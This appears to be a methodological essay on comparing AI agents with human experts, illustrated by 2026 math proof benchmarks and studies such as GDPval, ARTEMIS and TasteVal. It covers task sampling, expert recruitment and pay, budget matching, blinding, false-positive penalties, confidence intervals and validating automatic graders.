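*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June 2026 round. Contributors stated in advance how difficult their problems had been, and the organizers screened out problems that were easy to solve using existing literature. Four AI systems then had 24 hours to write proofs for ten problems. Thirty experts graded the anonymized proofs, with two or three referees for each. A proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions, meaning corrections so simple that the referee wouldn't need to check them.

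For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a passing answer. The time contributors had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether a system would pass. Larry Guth had spent the equivalent of three or four working days on a geometry problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks for a problem about equations with random noise, but one system solved it with a different approach that impressed the referees.

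The next round came close to saturating the test. In October, First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold that combines several models, solved nine of ten new problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and each problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's $36, or about $210 and $5 per correct solution. The writing had more room for improvement, since referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

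Incorrect proofs now lost points, to encourage systems not to answer when they were unsure. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's system declined five problems and solved three of the other five.

A benchmark made of unsolved problems isn't limited by what human experts can already do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Bloom chose conjectures difficult and interesting enough that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. The agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so grading doesn't require a known answer.

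With $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. One of these solutions settled a question that Erdős first asked in 1931.

AI now solves many open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. AI had already disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, and had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up".

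Success rates on open problems depend heavily on how evaluators choose the problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. The models offered a proof or counterexample for 125, and about 105 of these held up when a model reviewed them. The success rate was therefore just over half of the 200 conjectures, compared with 3% in the standard run of *FrontierMath Erdős*.

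The budgets and checks also differed, but many of the random conjectures were much easier. About 60% of the counterexamples that passed review in the first two rounds of attempts were on the standard list of things a specialist would try. Others relied on loose wording. One was so trivial that the people who posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude it. The people who wrote a recent paper may be the only ones who have tried to settle its conjecture, whereas many experts have tried and failed to settle a famous one over decades.

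## What the comparisons share, where they differ, and how to design one

The table sets out the main comparisons with experts described so far.

| Comparison | Source of tasks | Experts | Experts' time | Agent's budget | Judge | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, 2024 | 104 web challenges from testing firms | 5 testers, junior to principal | 40 hours | Ran for 28 minutes | Program | Flags captured | People had 23 minutes per challenge |
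| FireCompass | Not published | "Top" researchers, number not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Win rate | Outsiders can't check it |
| ARTEMIS | One live university network | 10 professionals | Up to 10 hours | First 10 hours of a 16-hour run | The researchers | Points for severity and complexity | One run per version of the agent |
| RE-Bench | 7 research tasks from METR | Machine-learning engineers | 2 to 32 hours | Same hours | Program | Score on each task | Equal hours are not equal effort or cost |
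| METR time horizon | 228 mostly technical tasks | Professionals, about 5 years' experience | As fast as they can | Time doesn't affect the score | Mostly programs | Task length at 50% success | Experts only set the difficulty |
| GDPval | 220 public tasks from professionals' own work | 1 per task, 14 years' experience on average | 7 hours on average | 3 attempts per task | Experts who see unlabelled files | Wins and ties | No second professional did the tasks |
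| Remote Labor Index | 240 finished projects, mostly freelance | 1 per project | 28.9 hours on average | Up to 24 hours and $50 to $150 (2026) | 3 evaluators who know which work is human | Share a client would accept | Leaves out most writing |
| Mercor | 4 simplified accounting tasks | 12 licensed accountants | Mostly 0.5 to 3 hours | Under 10 minutes per attempt | Fixed criteria | Criteria met | Few tasks, too easy for the model |
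| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | 1 new problem | 12 finalists | 2 days | 2 days | Program | Contest score | One narrow problem |
| First Proof, June 2026 | 10 unpublished research problems | Mathematicians who had already solved them | Days to weeks | 24 hours | 2 or 3 referees, anonymized proofs | Proofs that pass | People and AI worked under different conditions |

An evaluator has to pay for each expert's work on each task, so most of these studies have either many tasks or many experts per task, but not both. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have hundreds of tasks but only one professional on each. The ARTEMIS study and the AtCoder final put ten or more people on a single target, which gives little evidence of how the same people would do on another. Having 12 people do each of GDPval's 220 public tasks, which take seven hours on average, would take about 18,500 hours. XBOW could afford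 to put five testers on 104 challenges only because the challenges were short.

Suppose an evaluator can pay for a few hundred hours of expert work and wants to know whether an agent finds errors in firms' ledgers as well as accountants do. The evaluator would face these choices, roughly in order.

### Sampling the tasks

The safest way to choose tasks is to list all the jobs of the relevant kind and draw from the list at random. For instance, an evaluator could draw 40 of the ledgers that an audit firm checked last year. The evaluator should also publish how many of the drawn ledgers it dropped, and why.

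Tasks taken from finished work are realistic, but the results may already be public. Brand and Burnham note that some of the Remote Labor Index's projects are online. Its builders block those pages, although copies may survive elsewhere. Commissioned tasks avoid this problem, but the people who write them may favour work that is easy to describe.

Many benchmark builders keep only the tasks that current models fail, so that the benchmark takes longer to saturate. This exaggerates progress because some of the failures were due to chance. The same model would pass a few of the selected tasks on a second try, so not all of a newer model's gain is real improvement. Rerunning the old model on the selected tasks shows how large the effect is.

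The tasks also need to allow scores well above the experts'. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with people at choosing and interpreting machine-learning experiments. They accepted a task only if the best achievable score was far above what an expert could reach, and they spent about 30 hours designing and building each one. If a task doesn't allow such scores, an agent can get full marks every time, as Claude Opus 5 did on Mercor's tasks.

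### Recruiting and paying experts

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from May 2026, recommends comparing AI with ordinary adults instead of experts. It proposes a representative sample of people with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. This comparison suits a question about human abilities in general, but it would make the ledger agent look excellent, because most adults can't audit a ledger.

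A milder form of the same mistake is to recruit experts in the wrong speciality. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, matched each participant's field to the questions. It also kept these participants separate from the experts who had helped build the benchmark, who would have known too much. A mismatch shows up as "expert" scores far below what the task writers expected, so asking the writers for a forecast in advance is an easy check. Mercor's writers predicted 30% for junior accountants, who then scored 37%, so poor recruitment probably doesn't explain the low scores.

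Experts may also need time to prepare, since a model's training has already covered much of the published literature. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of their 24 experts to spend four to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting.

They then used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. With eight tasks, an average of three people attempted each one. The best of three is a stricter standard than the average expert, because a model has to be better than about 79% of experts to have an even chance of beating the best of three chosen at random. Part of the best attempt's lead may also be luck.

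For *PICon* (2026), which tests how consistently AI agents play a character, researchers interviewed people in five waves and stopped recruiting at 63, when the average scores had settled. This stopping rule is weaker than it sounds because each enlarged group was compared with the previous one, which it contained. The group of 63 included the earlier 53, so their averages could hardly differ. It is better to decide in advance how narrow the interval around the result has to be and recruit enough people to achieve that.

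Each way of paying people encourages a different kind of work:

- A flat fee, as in the ARTEMIS study, gives people no reason to continue once they have done enough. A sign of this is that most of them stop well before the limit.
- A fee per task rewards speed. Biologists who took the tests in *ABC-Bench* (2026) got $200 for each task they finished and had at most five hours, so a quick finisher earned far more per hour than a thorough one.
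- An hourly wage rewards slowness, unless it comes with a reason to do well. METR paid the software maintainers in its review by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

Readers need to know which choices the evaluator made, but published reports often leave them out. Akhtar and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, note that human baselines are often unavailable or inconsistently measured, and they designed their saturation index to work without such baselines. For *HumanVQA* (2026), researchers checked the reports of 101 benchmarks that test how well models interpret images. Only 49 reports included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

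*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that the developers reported many details inconsistently and a few not at all.

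### Permitting AI tools

A ban on AI gives the clearest comparison between an agent and unaided people, but the evaluator has to enforce it. *ABC-Bench* checked for AI use by taking screenshots while the biologists worked and comparing their answers with those of AI models. If the accountants secretly used AI, their reports would probably repeat the models' unusual mistakes, and the gap between the two sides would shrink.

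Banning the experts in a comparison from using AI is becoming less practical as more of them refuse to work without it. Fewer employers also need to know how an agent compares with an expert working without AI. A firm whose accountants already use AI needs to know whether the agent alone does as well as an accountant with AI, because only that comparison shows what the accountant still contributes.

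Jaffe and Sherburn let experts use AI to run experiments, but not to design them or interpret the results. Experts and models both described the experiments they wanted, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out. This separates judgment from programming skill, but it leaves out any advantage that comes from both making the judgments and writing the code.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives everyone AI but randomly assigns people to different models. In the pilot, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody has to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the result compares two models rather than AI with no AI, and it comes from a single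 task.

### Matching time or cost

Equal hours tend to favour agents, and equal spending favours a cheap agent even more. In *TasteVal*, experts and models instead had the same computing budget for their experiments, which was 40 hours on one chip with one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much of this budget each side needed:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

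If an expert reaches a score after 40 hours of computing and a model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The budget doesn't include the computing a model uses to think, but Opus 5.5's attempts still cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts', so it could have made about 30 attempts for each expert attempt if the researchers had matched costs.

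The choice of measure also affects how fast AI seems to improve. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only final scores with the expert's, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months and no acceleration.

The right way to match budgets depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the winner changes with the budget, a result at one budget is misleading, so the evaluator should record both sides' scores throughout the task and publish the full curve of score against budget, along with the costs. For the ledgers, the evaluator could save each side's draft report after one, two, four and eight hours.

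### Fixing the agent's scaffold in advance

Elicitation can inflate a score if evaluators try several prompts and tools on the test itself and report the best result, because they are then selecting partly for luck. Suppose five scaffolds are all as good as the accountants, and each enters 20 contests against them. The best of the five will win about 63% of its contests on average, through luck alone. Evaluators can detect the inflation when the winning scaffold does worse on new ledgers.

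The remedy is to develop the scaffold on one set of tasks and test it on another. Ginsburg reports that developers refined an AI system on the 2025 informatics olympiad problems, on which an earlier version had scored 502 points. They then ran it during the 2026 contest, on problems that had not existed when they built it, and it outscored every contestant.

Comparisons between models need comparable scaffolds too. According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI ran its own models on GDPval with web search and a tool for running code, but ran Claude models through Anthropic's public website, and gave no details for Gemini or Grok. Either set-up may be reasonable, but part of the difference in scores could come from the scaffolds rather than the models.

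The evaluator should also decide beforehand how to count refusals. In the ARTEMIS study, agents that refused the task had no findings. When Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn treated the results as missing data. This could make a model look better than it is if it refuses tasks it would have done badly on, so they also scored every model on only the other seven tasks. Opus 5.5's multiplier fell only slightly, from 2.30 to 2.25.

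*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators state which analyses they planned in advance and how they handled multiple comparisons and decisions to stop early. A plan published before the first run would provide most of this information.

### Blinding the judges

Removing names and shuffling the reports takes little effort and prevents the most obvious bias. Other participants may need blinding too. In *TasteVal*, the coding agent didn't know whether its instructions came from a person or a model, so it couldn't work harder for one of them.

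Blinding doesn't make judges agree. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared research plans that AI agents wrote with and without added skills. The experts' average ratings of the two kinds of plan differed by less than two experts typically disagreed about the same plan. Individual disagreements average out over many ratings, but only if the experts share some idea of quality. These experts may not have, because their ratings of overall quality had a negative intraclass correlation, which means that two ratings of the same plan were no more alike than ratings of different plans.

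The study recommends more experts, training with example cases, and separate scores for qualities such as factual correctness and method. However, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) points out that clinicians may disagree because the evidence is changing or the profession has no consensus. Using training to force agreement in such cases would hide real uncertainty.

The evaluator can detect both problems by having several judges assess each pair and including some pairs in which accountants wrote both reports. If the judges can't agree on those pairs, they won't give a reliable verdict on the agent. METR's review by software maintainers included a similar check, using human fixes.

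### Charging for false positives

Without a penalty for false reports, an entrant's best strategy is to report everything, and the sign of this mistake is a winner with a very long list. If the penalty is too large, cautious entrants will report only what they are certain of.

Nobody can set the right charge without knowing how much a missed error and an hour spent checking a false one cost a particular firm. The evaluator can avoid the choice by reporting the charge at which the winner changes. Suppose the agent reports 12 real errors and 30 false ones, and an accountant reports nine real errors and one false one. If a real error earns one point and a false report costs f points, the scores are equal when:

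12 − 30f = 9 − f, so f = 3/29, or about 0.1

The agent is better only for firms that would check ten or more false reports to find one more real error.

The same calculation works for the ARTEMIS study, which deducted no points for false reports. The better version of ARTEMIS beat the third-place professional by 5.2 points and submitted two invalid findings. Deducting 2.6 points for each, about a quarter of the average score for its valid findings, would have erased its lead.

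In some contests, penalties hardly affect the ranking. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists a five-minute penalty, but ranks entrants by points and uses time only to break ties. This works for programming problems, which the contest's computer checks, but it doesn't work for ledgers.

### How certain a win rate is

Suppose the agent wins 13 of 20 contests against accountants, a win rate of 65%. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval is Wilson's formula, where p is the win rate, n the number of contests and z = 1.96:

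interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives an interval of about 43% to 82%, which includes 50%, so the agent and the accountants could be equally good. If the agent won 130 of 200 contests, the interval would be about 58% to 71%, which excludes 50%.

An evaluator can calculate in advance how many independent contests are needed. If the agent's true win rate is 65%, about 85 contests give an 80% chance of showing that it is better than the accountants. If the true rate is 60%, the low end of FireCompass's figure, the number rises to about 194.

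These calculations assume the contests are independent. Suppose the 20 contests come from ten ledgers, with the same two accountants working on each. An agent that is good at a certain kind of ledger will tend to beat both accountants on it, so the second result adds less information than the first.

Say the agent beats both accountants on five ledgers, beats one of them on three and loses to both on two. That makes 13 wins. The correlation between the two results on the same ledger, written ρ, is 0.34, and a standard formula gives the number of independent contests that would be equally informative:

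effective number = contests / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 20 / (1 + 0.34) = 15

Here m is the number of contests per ledger. With 15 contests instead of 20, the interval widens to between 40% and 84%.

The accountants create a second kind of dependence, which can be more serious. The same 13 wins could be ten out of ten against one accountant and three out of ten against the other. The agent would then be far better than one of them and worse than the other, and with only two accountants, nobody could tell which is more typical. With more ledgers, the evaluator could measure the agent's record against these two people more precisely but would learn nothing about the rest of the profession. Results can also depend on each other through the agent's work, if the evaluator compares a single report by the agent with both accountants' reports.

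Jaffe and Sherburn allow for some of this by resampling. They repeatedly draw a random set of tasks, then a random set of the model's runs within each task, and see how much the result varies. Opus 5.5 made 42 attempts, six at each of seven tasks, yet the upper end of its interval is almost four times the lower end. The resampling covers tasks and runs but not experts, so the true uncertainty is larger. With more experts per task, they could have resampled the experts too.

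For a given number of contests, using new ledgers and new accountants each time is therefore usually better than reusing either. But an evaluator who wants to know how much accountants differ needs several of them to work on the same ledger.

### Using a few comparisons to check cheaper tests

The main objection to comparisons with experts is that they are slow and expensive, and some can't be repeated. METR's estimate for 50 long tasks was 3,200 hours. The university in the ARTEMIS study fixed the weaknesses that the testers found, so a new agent would face a different network.

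Results also go out of date, because both the agents and the tasks change within months. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks are written as if a date that has passed were still in the future. One is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened. Barton expects benchmarks to move towards work that was once impossible or too expensive for people, which would leave no human result to compare with.

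These are good reasons not to use experts for every new model. An evaluator can instead run a cheap automatic test on everything and have experts judge a small sample to see how far the test can be trusted. Judging also takes less time than doing the work. At the speeds measured for GDPval, experts would need about 180 hours to review 100 pieces of work and about 670 hours to produce them.

Whether this works depends on how well automatic scores predict experts' judgments, and the evidence is mixed. *ClawTrack* (2026) had an AI judge and three experts score individual steps in agents' logs. *PAST-Bench* (2026) compared an AI judge with two of the study's authors on open-ended tasks for personal agents. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts and an AI judge chose the better of two AI-written research reports. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026)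 reports the maintainers' code review described earlier. The table also includes the automatic graders for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

| What was judged | Automatic score against experts | Experts against one another |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps in agents' logs (*ClawTrack*) | Correlation of 0.91 | Not given here |
| Open-ended agent tasks (*PAST-Bench*) | Within 0.25 of the experts' average in 69% of cases | Within 0.25 of each other in 98% |
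| Pairs of research reports (*The Alien Space of Science*) | 68% agreement | 58% agreement |
| Professional work (GDPval) | 66% agreement | 71% agreement |
| Software repairs (METR) | Pass rate 24 points too high | 68% of accepted human fixes approved again |
| Freelance projects by GPT-5.5 (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% passed, against 6.3% by human evaluators | 94.4% agreement in the original study |

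The automatic judge did best on narrow questions with explicit criteria, as in *ClawTrack*, and worst on whole projects that somebody has to open and inspect. The two human scorers in *PAST-Bench* may have agreed so closely partly because both worked on the study. The automatic judge's apparent advantage over the experts on research reports is uncertain, because it rests on ten pairs and the judge's 95% interval of 54% to 80% includes the experts' 58%.

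A judge's scores would correlate perfectly with the experts' even if it gave every report 20 points too many, and a poor agent could then look acceptable. The evaluator therefore has to check how close the judge's scores are to the experts', as well as how strongly they correlate.

Suppose an automatic checker passes 60% of the agent's reports on 1,000 ledgers, and accountants review a random 100 of them. The evaluator can correct the score as follows:

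corrected score = automatic pass rate on all reports + average of (expert verdict − automatic verdict) on the reviewed ones

If the checker passed 24 reports that the accountants would reject, out of the 100 they reviewed, and never made the opposite mistake, the corrected score is 60 − 24 = 36%, with a standard error of 4.3 points. The accountants' 100 verdicts alone would have given a standard error of 4.8 points, so the 1,000 automatic verdicts add very little. If the checker had wrongly passed only five of the 100, the standard error would be 2.6 points, and the evaluator would need about 370 expert verdicts to match that without the checker. A few expert reviews can show that an automatic test is bad, but the test saves a lot of expert time only if it is already good.

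A correction may not carry over to other tasks or models. In METR's review, the gap between the tests and the maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx. GPT-5's code quality was also substantially worse than that of the Claude models, so applying the average correction to every model would have overstated GPT-5's performance. The Remote Labor Index's AI judge, which had been adjusted on older models, was far too lenient with GPT-5.5. Experts therefore need to review a fresh random sample for each new generation of agents, and the sample has to include work that passed the automatic test, because lenient grading shows up there.
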